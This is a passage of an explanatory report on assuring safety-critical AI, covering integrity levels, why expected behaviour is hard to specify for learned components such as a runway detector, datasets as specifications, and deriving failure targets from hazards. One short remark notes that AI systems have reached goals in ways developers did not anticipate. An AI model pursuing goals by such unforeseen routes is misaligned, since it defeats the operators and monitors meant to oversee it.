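# Assessing safety-critical AI systems: specifying expected behaviour and relating system quality to dataset quality

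## What does assessing a safety-critical AI system involve?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Common examples are flight controls, railway signalling, pacemakers and the shutdown equipment of nuclear plants. Before such a system goes into service, an assessor, usually a regulator or an independent body, checks the developers' evidence that it does what it should and that dangerous failures will be rare enough for its intended use. Engineers developed these assessment methods for hardware and hand-written software. Some newer systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour the developers fitted to data instead of programming it by hand, and much of the usual evidence does not exist for that component.

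One such component finds the runway in a camera image while an aircraft is landing. Daedalean built it into a landing aid for small aircraft, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through as a test case in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A camera on the nose takes the pictures, and a neural network picks out the runway. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position and its sideways and vertical deviation from the proper descent path. The pilot reads the result on a display, much as they would read guidance from the radio beams of an instrument landing system. The aid is for daytime landings in good visibility on hard-surfaced runways.

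In this version, the system only provides information to the pilot, who still decides whether to land or go around. Even so, EASA accepts that it can contribute to failures up to "Hazardous", the second most severe of four classes that run from Minor to Catastrophic. If it were connected to an autopilot, it could contribute to more severe failures.

### Hazards and the reliability they call for

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), takes its definitions from international standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the landing system, one hazard is guidance that shows the aircraft higher than it is. A pilot who trusted it on the last mile would hit the ground short of the runway.

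To find hazards, engineers check each function of the system against a list of prompts such as "none", "too much", "too late", "opposite" and "other than". For the runway detector, "none" means the system fails to report a runway in plain view. "Too late" means it reports the correct position two seconds late, and "other than" means it reports a taxiway as the runway.

For each hazard that needs one, the designers specify a safety function, which is intended to reach or keep a safe state, such as closing a valve to shut off flow before a vessel bursts. Engineers express how reliable the function must be, given the risk, as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, each with a target failure rate. The targets come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. According to *SILs explained*, an introduction from the engineering society SOE, the hazard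 analysis yields the safety functions, and a risk assessment then yields the level for each.

| Level | Used at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Used more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

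Suppose a vessel would burst about once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. The shut-off valve must cut the rate by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. This failure probability, 5 × 10⁻⁴, falls in SIL 3.

At its strictest, SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous running, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, rounds to 100,000. In that paper's example, the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes) is SIL 4 and train door control is SIL 3. For other industries, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives targets of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles, and for aircraft 10⁻⁷ per flight hour overall and 10⁻⁹ for each key component.

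*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* compares these rates with the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80 to 99%. A detector that processed ten images a second and got one in a hundred wrong would make 360 errors an hour. The gap is real, but the comparison is loose because a SIL covers only dangerous failures, and whether an error endangers anyone depends on the software that uses the detector's output.

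### Random and systematic failures

Random failures happen when hardware wears out, such as when a relay sticks or a valve corrodes. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but engineers can measure how often they happen by running many copies of the hardware for a long time. Systematic failures come from faults in specification, design or data, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists typical triggers for them, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, and wrong or missing sensor readings.

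Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. The rates in the table above do not apply directly to software because they describe random hardware failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Concepts and Requirements*. For software, the standards instead require developers to use more rigorous design, review and testing techniques at higher SILs, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains. A program "at SIL 4" has been developed with the care the standard demands at that level, but it has not been observed running for 100,000 years.

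A trained detector is also software, so it returns the same answer whenever it is given the same image. If it misses a runway once under certain light, it will miss it again under that light. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The report accepts this repeatability in principle but recommends treating the failures as random, because nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause them.

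*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) illustrates such an assessment with a learned sign detector. It treats the probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong answers over randomly drawn images, with the same chance of a miss on each draw. The randomness comes entirely from which image is drawn, so the probability holds only for the mix of images the analysts assumed. In the worst case the paper describes, the detector misses the same sign in image after image, so a vote across several images, which would correct an isolated error, confirms the wrong answer.

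### The conventional chain

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers develop a critical system without AI, using an autopilot as an example. The engineers first describe the environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the crew. They then state what the system must do in that environment, such as hold the aircraft within some range of a set altitude. Next, they do a hazard analysis to look for circumstances in which the system could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.

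Engineers use the hazards to derive safety requirements, which constrain the system and set tolerable failure rates. A requirement might state, for example, that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The engineers check the requirements against the hazards and repeat the process, because a remedy can introduce new hazards. For instance, a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can malfunction. Once the requirements settle, the engineers write a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check an implementation against. They divide it into requirements for each component, programmers write the code, and testers and reviewers check the code against the requirements.

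Outsiders often confuse two of these checks, verification and validation. Verification establishes that the implementation meets its specification and its safety requirements. Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones, so that a system meeting all of them would be safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, and every one caused by a system failure resulted from wrong or incomplete requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of a reading from one faulty sensor. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of that fault, and an assessor who only compared the code with its specification would have missed the omission.

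Traceability holds the chain together. It is a record that links each item to the one it came from and to the ones that came from it. This works as usual for the conventional parts of the landing system. Suppose the camera freezes and the display goes on showing guidance from an old picture. That hazard leads to a system requirement to withhold guidance when the camera fails, which in turn leads to a component requirement that the camera check raise a flag if no new picture arrives within, say, half a second. A few lines of code implement the check by comparing the time of the last picture with the clock, and a handful of tests stop the camera and check that the flag is raised.

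An assessor can use those links to conclude that every hazard is addressed and that all the code has a purpose. The links also show which hazard is no longer addressed if a test fails, and which tests to repeat if a programmer changes a line. The assessor can also generalise from the tests to untested cases. The code makes a single comparison against one threshold, so it will treat a camera that has been silent for three seconds the same as one that has been silent for two.

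The developers gather all of this into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be, for example, that the landing system is acceptably safe as an aid to pilots of small aircraft in daylight and clear weather. Narrower claims support it, and each of those ultimately rests on evidence such as a test record or an analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby value assurance cases because they give other people something definite to challenge before an authority allows the system into service.

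Adelard explains that the case for a computer-based system in the British civil nuclear sector has two parts. The first shows that the developers followed good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the finished system. The second is a thorough assessment by people independent of the developers.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

In supervised learning, the kind behind the runway detector, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the correct output, called the label. Here the input is an image and the label marks the four corners of the runway. The model is a function f with a large number of adjustable values, its weights w. Training searches for weights that make the average error over the N examples small:

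(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and L a measure of how far the model's answer lies from the label.

The developers divide their examples into three sets. They use training data to adjust the model's weights, and validation data to check progress along the way and choose between candidate models. "Validation" here is unrelated to the validation of requirements. They keep test data apart until the end, to measure how the finished model performs on examples not used to make it. For the runway detector, a separate group prepares the test data, and the developers have no access to them.

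A hazard can be traced to requirements on the learned component, but not to the component's individual weights. For example, the hazard of guidance that places the aircraft too high leads to a system requirement on the error in vertical position, which leads to a component requirement on how accurately the network must locate the runway's corners. No further requirement leads to any particular weight, and no engineer chose a weight for a reason that a reviewer could look up. Adelard draws the usual development diagram, with requirements descending on one side and tests ascending on the other, but leaves a gap where the AI element belongs. The detailed requirements are missing there, as are many of the checks that would have compared the implementation against them.

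The traceability gap in AI systems is limited to the outcome of training. IET notes that the learning algorithm, the program that adjusts the weights, is ordinary code that conventional standards can cover. EASA keeps its requirements-based method for the system as a whole and seeks a replacement only for the design layers that rely on learning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

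A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a network's weights about how it will respond to a given image, so independent assessors mostly have to test it from the outside. The results are weak evidence about untested images, because the network may give quite different answers for two images that look alike to a person.

Repairing a neural network also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer fixes a bug in the camera check by correcting the faulty lines, but when the network misses runways in low sun, the developers add images and retrain it. The new weights can change its answers on any image, including those it used to get right, so Adelard concludes that every such change requires repeating all the tests. It also doubts that following good practice helps as much as it does for ordinary software, because good practice is meant to catch faults as intent passes from one stage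 of development to the next, and here the intent doesn't pass through stages that anyone can inspect.

The training data contains part of the missing specification, because for most images the label is the only record of the correct answer. Assessors therefore need to know which conditions the data should cover. They use the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. EASA applies the term ODD to the learned component and uses a coarser "operational domain" to describe the system around it. The conditions listed for the runway detector include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, angle of descent, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image.

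Each condition needs a range and a distribution, and some ranges depend on others. On a typical three-degree descent, an aircraft is about 97 metres up at one nautical mile from the runway and about 290 metres up at three nautical miles. An ODD that allowed every altitude at every distance would include many images that no landing aircraft sees. EASA makes a correct and complete ODD a precondition for adequate data, but largely leaves developers to work out how to write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers including staff of the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format for writing ODDs.

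## Why is the expected behaviour so hard to specify?

A complete specification of the runway detector would give the correct output for every image the camera could deliver. Nobody has written one, for several largely unrelated reasons. An assessor needs to tell these reasons apart because more careful writing can resolve only some of them.

### Developers turn to learning when they lack a rule

Adelard reasons that if developers had a definite way of finding the expected output for every input, they could probably program it directly and would not need AI. Projects that use machine learning are therefore mostly those where developers had no such method from the start. On this view, developers choose machine learning because they lack a specification, so its absence is not a sign of careless engineering.

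*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs as well, so it is hard to find a second, different solution to compare with the first. The white paper comes from a working group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF.

Expected behaviour is easier to specify when a network replaces a function that engineers already have, to save memory or time. Researchers did this with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had computed the advice for a dense grid of encounters, but the table took up gigabytes. Small networks that imitate the table need only a few megabytes. The table specifies the expected behaviour everywhere except between grid points, so an assessor can compare such a network with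 it entry by entry.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one. It is easy to check that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, but hard to find a good timetable. A specification only has to make checking possible, so a problem can have a specification even when no practical program solves it.

The runway detector falls in between. Developers can calculate where each corner of the runway should appear in the image from the corners' surveyed positions and the camera's exact position and orientation. If the camera has a focal length of f pixels, a runway W metres wide at a distance of Z metres spans about f · W / Z pixels. With f = 2,000, a 30-metre runway spans 32 pixels at one nautical mile and 11 pixels at three. Developers can use this rule to label images from flights with precise position records. The detector cannot use it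 during a landing, because the aircraft's position is what the system is meant to find. Developers therefore lack a rule for calculating the corner positions from the detector's own inputs.

### Everyday concepts have no sharp edges

Delseny and colleagues use a requirement to detect pedestrians to illustrate a different problem. The Merriam-Webster dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer can write "person" instead, which matches the intention better but is vaguer, and the dictionary then defines "person" as "human". Each step replaces one word with another that is supposedly simpler, but none produces anything a programmer could test for in an image.

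The wording "pedestrian" is fairly clear but arguably invalid, as the white paper acknowledges in a footnote, because it excludes people the car must not hit. "Person" includes them but is too vague to check. In the conventional chain, "pedestrian" therefore fails validation, while "person" hinders verification.

Delseny and colleagues note that every definition outside mathematics has some of this vagueness. They think a "semantic gap" between the concept in the specification and the data the system receives makes it more apparent in the tasks where machine learning excels. A pressure limit for a vessel is also written in words, but a gauge can measure pressure. No instrument measures whether something is human, and the car receives a grid of brightness values.

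Developers can settle many questions about who counts as a pedestrian by listing cases, such as wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles and children on scooters. The exact boundary between categories often hardly matters. If a car must avoid both cyclists and pedestrians, confusing them does little harm unless the software predicts their movements differently. But developers can't use such a list to decide how much of a person behind a parked van must be visible before a missed detection counts as an error.

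Runways have similar borderline cases. At some airports, landing aircraft must touch down beyond a displaced threshold, a line painted some way along the pavement. The near "corners" of the runway could be at the start of the pavement or at this line, which may be hundreds of metres further on. One sentence in the labelling instructions resolves this, if somebody anticipates the problem. It is much harder to write a rule for when a runway under patchy snow is still visible enough to report.

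### Nobody can list what the environment will contain

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use "open context" for an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the desired behaviour under every set of conditions. Roads are the standard example. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that the operational design domain (ODD) of a highly automated vehicle can never be complete. An ODD divides the world into what the designers consider relevant and what they leave out. Anything physically possible can happen, so every such division leaves out something relevant, but without one the specification would never end. For example, designers who know the typical conditions on a motorway well can still overlook a cyclist riding there illegally.

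Even within the runway detector's ODD, splitting each of the eight conditions into five bands gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, although some cannot occur together. The eight conditions also leave out details such as whether a maintenance truck is on the runway.

Behaviour can be specified even when the range of possible inputs is large. In the check for a frozen camera, one rule is right for every length of silence. An open environment makes specification hard when a short rule gives the wrong answer in a case that nobody foresaw. The rule "brake for any object ahead" covers objects that no designer has imagined, but it also stops a car on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag. To add an exception for bags, somebody has to think of bags and then specify how a bag differs from a rock of the same size.

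Rueß and Burton point out that the operating domain can also shift over time and produce conditions that nobody considered during design. A specification that was adequate at approval can then become inadequate even if nobody changes the system.

### Some tasks have several right answers, or none known in advance

A driver who comes up behind a stopped delivery van may wait or pull around it. If the training data record what one driver did, the other choice counts as an error, though both may be safe. A partial specification reduces this problem by setting limits that every acceptable answer must respect, without choosing one answer.

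Expected behaviour is harder to specify when nobody knows the right answer, as in Adelard's example of complex optimisation. An assessor can compare the system's solution with the best one found so far, but a strange solution may be a failure or an improvement. Some AI systems have reached their goals in ways their developers did not anticipate. The first steps of a good plan can look so much like a malfunction that an operator or automatic monitor stops it.

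This affects whether the system should report the runway's corners much more than where it should place them, since each corner has one true location in each image. In haze, whether approximate guidance is better than none depends on what the pilot would otherwise rely on.

### Requirements concern the world, but the component receives signals

In 1995 the software engineer Michael Jackson separated requirements from specifications, a distinction that Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) apply to AI in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. A requirement concerns things in the world. A specification concerns only what the world and the machine share, such as sensor readings and outputs. Assumptions about the world have to connect them:

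assumptions about the world + specification ⇒ requirement

The landing system's requirement is to display a position close to the aircraft's true position. The network's specification might be to place each corner within two pixels of its true place in the image. Suppose the conventional software calculates distance from the runway's apparent width, using the formula above and the runway's actual width from an airport database. If the database gives 45 metres for a runway that is 30 metres wide, the calculated distance will be 1.5 times the true distance. The system will then fail its requirement even if the network meets its specification perfectly, because the assumption that the database is correct is false.

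Conventional systems face this gap too. A barometric altimeter measures air pressure, while the crew wants height, but physics relates the two, so engineers can calculate how far the reading will drift when the weather changes. No comparable law relates pixel values to the presence of a runway, so developers substitute something they can measure, usually performance on a dataset. Roth and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies, since developers can't directly observe a quality like robustness (holding up on inputs unlike the training data) and have to infer it.

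A proxy can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. The runway detector's average corner error might fall because the network does better on thousands of easy midday images, even as it does worse on a few dozen in low sun. Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where developers improve one specified measure at the expense of the main task or of other measures. They examined 74 prominent research papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured some property beyond performance on the main task. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the measure, but they studied the effect on other measures in only 48. Fifty-nine of the 74 papers contained no advice on how developers should use the results. The sample consists of highly cited academic work, so it is weak evidence about practice in safety-critical companies.

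### Is the dataset the specification?

When developers cannot write a rule for the expected behaviour, they collect examples of it. They usually start from a brief instruction, such as identifying the people in an image, and assemble labelled images to match. Because these data then drive the system's behaviour, Adelard concludes that the training data provide the specification. Delseny and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the dataset is part of the specification and complements the written requirements. They add that for some functions the dataset may be the only way to state what the developers want.

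The claim that the dataset is the whole specification is hard to defend when a label is wrong. If a picture of a taxiway were labelled "runway", it would be correct under this claim to report that taxiway as a runway. An engineer would call this a labelling error, judging the label against an intention that lies outside the data. The data also specify the answer only for the images they contain. Networks that fit the same examples can disagree about a new image, and the examples alone do not determine which network is right.

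The weaker claim avoids both problems and still implies a lot of work for developers. Delseny and colleagues infer that a dataset must meet the standards for any other item in a specification, including correctness, completeness and consistency. Reviewers should therefore query an ambiguous label as readily as an ambiguous requirement. The dataset may also need properties that written requirements don't, such as being representative of the real environment.

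A network, however, learns what its training data contain, whether or not the developers intended it. Suppose the labellers put the near corners at the start of the pavement on every runway with a displaced threshold. The network learns to do the same. If the people who prepared the test images read the instructions in the same way, the network also scores well on the test, and the mistake goes undetected because the training and test data both specify it as correct behaviour.

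Training can add accidental patterns in the same way. If all the training flights went to well-kept airports, every runway in the data has bright white edge lines, and the network may come to depend on those lines and miss a runway with worn paint. This dependence is in no requirement, and no reviewer approved it. Delseny and colleagues list this as an open problem. They say developers need a way to identify the behaviours that training has added, judge their effect on safety, and accept or reject them, as well as a criterion for when to stop revising the specification in response. Part of the specification therefore emerges after the implementation, instead of before it as in the conventional chain.

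### What automotive perception teams report

Much of the evidence on how developers cope comes from interviews in the Swedish car industry. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023) is based on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants worked on perception, the software that detects what is around a car, and included product owners, machine learning engineers, testers and a safety engineer. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and counted the participants who raised each topic.

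| Topic | Interviews in which it came up | Participants who discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking requirements down into smaller ones | 100% | 90% |
| Writing and documenting specifications | 100% | 68% |
| Operational design domains | 100% | 63% |
| Scenarios and rare cases | 86% | 58% |
| Traceability | 57% | 37% |

These figures show what people talked about when researchers asked them about requirements. They do not show how many teams fail at each task.

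One participant described starting from a top-level goal, such as colliding with an object no more than once in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system. This works until it reaches the learned component. Another participant could roughly convert a requirement on the car's function into a required accuracy, but could not say how precisely annotators, the people who label the images, should therefore work. The developers had to work that out, and some information was lost in the process. A third thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements at all, and expected to start with a rough set and learn from road tests exactly what behaviour the team wanted.

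The pedestrian problem also came up in practice. One participant asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough variety of children, and whether to measure that variety by the children's size in the image, their surroundings or something else. Another described annotators who had to mark whether other vehicles were in the car's own lane and did not know what to answer while the car was changing lanes.

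*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same interviews to study data and labelling. One interviewee's customers required that no pedestrian ever be missed, which covers every case but gives a developer almost no guidance. Another interviewee said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same instructions differently, so the same type of object was given different classes in different images. That interviewee's team considered this a bigger problem than outlines that were a couple of pixels off.

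The researchers then asked 25 people at a workshop, five of them earlier interviewees, to vote on which labelling issues mattered most. Consistency came first with five of the 31 votes (16%), but the next issues got four each, so the order at the top means little. Pixel precision got no votes, but this result may not apply to the runway detector. With the camera described above, two pixels at three nautical miles correspond to almost six metres, a fifth of the runway's width.

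A safety engineer in the same study said that the team develops the ODD by testing the function, finding conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and adding restrictions until the remaining triggers are acceptable. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the ODD partly describes what the system turned out to handle. An assessor who treats it as an independent statement of requirements will give it too much weight.

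More recent interviews show that requirements can also become outdated as a system changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team leaves uncorrected and has to deal with later. One form is semantic drift, where the written requirements no longer match what the system does. For instance, a team might retrain a model to predict where objects will be several seconds ahead without updating the document that sets the prediction horizon or the acceptable error. Testing also falls behind, because new versions change the system's behaviour faster than the team can check it. One machine learning engineer said the main requirement for a new version was to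 make sure that any loss of performance was justified by a more important gain elsewhere, a policy under which the accepted behaviour changes with every release.

Saeeda and Abraham asked specifically about changing requirements, so their interviewees could be expected to mention it. They did not measure how much debt any team had or whether it led to failures. Their interviewees also came largely from the same Swedish industry as those in the earlier studies, so the three papers are not three independent confirmations. The papers are good evidence that experienced teams run into these problems, but weak evidence about how common or dangerous the problems are.

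### Does the difficulty come from AI?

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers blame AI for problems that any automated vehicle would have. They trace much of the difficulty to the open environment and to how poorly engineers define what the vehicle should do in it. Both problems would be the same if programmers had written every line of the software by hand.

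In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The safety goal is not to hit vulnerable road users. The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time because it cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The underlying problem is that nobody specified that the environment contains hidden areas where people may be. The analysis up to this point includes nothing about how the car works. AI comes in only at the next step, where the omission leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

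Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that some problems are specific to AI, including the choice of labels, the distribution of classes in the data, the opacity of large models and the large changes in output that small changes in input can cause. Rueß and Burton make nearly the same distinction, between difficulties that come from the task and those that come from the technique.

Adelard, by contrast, attributes the lack of complete requirements to data-driven behaviour, which it treats as the property that sets AI apart from conventional systems. But its own reasons mostly support the other side, because it says that requirements are incomplete when developers use AI for tasks that are subjective or need human judgement, and subjectivity and the need for judgement are features of the task. Nolte and colleagues have the better argument about where the gaps originate, though their case is hypothetical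 and they do not count how many real failures come from each source.

Adelard is more persuasive about what happens after a specification leaves a gap. A programmer who meets a case the specification does not cover must either handle it or leave it out, and a reviewer can find either choice in the code. Training fills the same gap with behaviour that nobody chose or can read. The selection argument also links the two positions, because without learning, nobody could have built systems for many of the tasks that nobody can specify, and those tasks would never have reached a safety assessor.

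How hard it is to decide what a system should do varies with the application. Airports are far more regulated than city streets, and engineers can write down most of what the landing system should do without mentioning a neural network. The main remaining difficulty is the learned step from pixels to corners. For a driverless car, deciding how to behave is a much larger share of the problem.

A failure in California shows how hard it can be to separate the two. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state restricted the company's permit, barring its cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a video of a Waymo trying to get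 past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. After the restriction, the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The intended behaviour was clear, at least in outline. Waymo said the defect may cause a car to inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from it. Waymo had issued an earlier recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), so it already knew that its cars should stay out of such places.

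Waymo's description of the defect fits several causes. The software may have failed to recognise the closure, recognised it but planned badly, or lacked adequate instructions for a car already inside it. Developers of a hand-written driving program would also have to decide whether a few cones without a sign close a lane, and whether a car among road workers should stop or drive out through the cones. If a learned component was at fault, the developers would still have to retrain it and repeat the tests after making these decisions.

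## What can be specified instead?

Developers who cannot state the correct output for every image can still specify narrower requirements precisely. They can specify how the whole aircraft must land, how often the detector may fail, or what relations its outputs must satisfy. They can also use human performance as a benchmark, or specify how people must label the data. Each of these approaches is incomplete, so a project usually needs several.

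### Specifying the landing instead of the detector

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) approaches the problem through formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. The paper considers it hard, and perhaps impossible, to write such a specification for a component that imitates human perception. It also suggests that this may be unnecessary, because engineers can instead specify the behaviour of the entire system, or of a part large enough to describe precisely.

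Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. In a follow-up survey, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this rule as a formula for an emergency braking system:

G [ car moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ ]

G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not involve images, labels or networks, so an assessor can check it by measuring distances on a test track or in a simulator that records every position.

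A landing can be specified in the same way. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) sets limits on how far the aircraft may stray from the descent path, how far from the target point it may touch down, and how fast it may fly and descend around touchdown. The researchers then used a tool to search for simulated landings that broke a limit. They set no limit on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because controlling speed and pitch can reasonably prevent a stall. An assessor can question an omission like that without knowing anything about neural networks.

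A system-level specification doesn't define how good the detector has to be. It also makes failures hard to trace, since an aircraft that lands too far to the left may have a poor detector or a poor autopilot. Proofs about large systems are practical only if engineers can split them into proofs about the parts, which requires a specification for each part. In earlier work, Seshia and several co-authors derived conditions on a network's inputs from the system's rule. But in the survey, Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions only show where to search for failures and are not a specification of the network.

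Seshia and colleagues suggest that an approximate "likely specification", which software could infer from observed behaviour, could be enough for testing the component. This is risky if the behaviour comes from the detector under assessment. If that detector always places the near corners a little too far away, the inferred specification would require that error.

Perception contracts link the two levels more directly. A contract limits how far the position estimated from the camera may be from the true one, depending on where the aircraft is and on conditions such as light. Engineers prove that the aircraft lands safely whenever the error stays within the contract, then test whether the learned detector meets it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) applied this to a landing aircraft and to a drone flying through a series of gates. The analysis also identified conditions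 that might break the safety requirement, such as a low sun. The proof covers the flight control, but confidence that the detector will meet its contract on untested images still rests on the tests.

### Deriving a target from a hazard

To be useful for safety, a requirement on how well the detector must perform has to specify a range of inputs, a type of error and a tolerated rate for that error. "The detector shall be 99% accurate" gives only a rate. Under that requirement, missing a runway and reporting a taxiway as a runway count as the same error, although a pilot would respond to them very differently.

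Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes (2022), in *Towards Perspective-Based Specification of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, offer a template with separate thresholds for measures such as precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports). They note that teams often can't set the thresholds at the start because they have to experiment to find out what is achievable. For a safety function, an assessor should therefore be suspicious of the thresholds and ask whether they came from the hazard analysis or from the score of the best model so far.

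Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, derive a threshold from hazards for a runway detector much like the one in the running example. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. They call their hazard table notional, and these are four of its five rows:

| Function | Failure | Severity | Tolerated probability per approach |
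|---|---|---|---|
| Provide the aircraft's attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide the aircraft's location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Determine height above ground | No estimate | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect the runway | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ |

A missed runway is rated only "Major", one class below "Hazardous", because the detector is a small part of the system. It passes the corners to conventional software that calculates the aircraft's position and tracks the corners from image to image. A health monitor then checks whether the corners form a plausible runway and whether the position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft also has satellite navigation and may receive the radio beams of an instrument landing system. The detector is active only during the approach, so the team expresses its target per approach rather than per flight hour.

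The paper doesn't show the arithmetic behind the 10⁻⁴, but a fault tree, which works backwards from a hazard to the component failures that would together cause it, can produce such a number. Suppose an aircraft may lose all guidance on no more than one approach in ten million, and that this happens only if the camera system and satellite navigation both fail. If satellite navigation is unavailable on one approach in 1,000, the camera system may fail on

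10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

of approaches, provided the two fail independently. That is plausible here, because low sun does not disturb a satellite receiver. It would not be plausible if the backup were a second camera. The same detector would need a target of 10⁻⁷ on an aircraft without satellite navigation, so the number belongs to one design and can't be copied to another.

An assessor should also question the published figure of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Durand and colleagues reproduce a chart from an aviation guideline that limits Major failures to one in 100,000 flight hours. For an aircraft that makes one approach per flight hour, the published figure is ten times that limit, and they do not explain the difference.

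A requirement based on the last row might read: "On daylight approaches, within four nautical miles of the runway, the detector shall fail to detect the runway on no more than one approach in 10,000." This specifies the range, error and rate, but covers only missed runways. A detector that reported a taxiway as the runway would not violate it. That error leads to a wrong location, for which the table's limit is only 10⁻⁷, so it needs a separate requirement. The detector's limit can be looser than 10⁻⁷ only to the extent that the health monitor catches such mistakes.

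The team then estimated how often its detector failed. It described approaches by distance and angle of descent, and gave each of these two conditions a probability distribution. It ran the detector on simulated images chosen by an algorithm that concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the target. The team had stopped the algorithm early, at 33 rounds, to show what a developer might do after missing a target.

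One option is to improve the model. The team recommends telling developers only the general characteristics of the failures, because developers who trained on the failed test images could fix the errors on those images and little else. Another option is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where the example met the target. This narrows the ODD without improving the detector. On a three-degree descent, the aircraft is about 194 metres up at that distance, so the system would have to work without the camera until then. If the hazard analysis assumed the camera would help from further out, the engineers would have to revise the analysis.

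### From single images to whole approaches

The estimate and the target in this example measure different things. Each simulated image represents one combination of distance and angle, so the estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ is the share of conditions in which the detector fails, weighted by how common they are. The target is a share of approaches, and on every approach the aircraft passes through the whole range of distances while the camera takes images all the way down.

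Converting one into the other requires knowing how misses cluster. Suppose the tracking software can bridge four missed images but loses the runway at the fifth, and that the detector misses 1% of images. If every miss is independent of the others, the probability that it misses five given images is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

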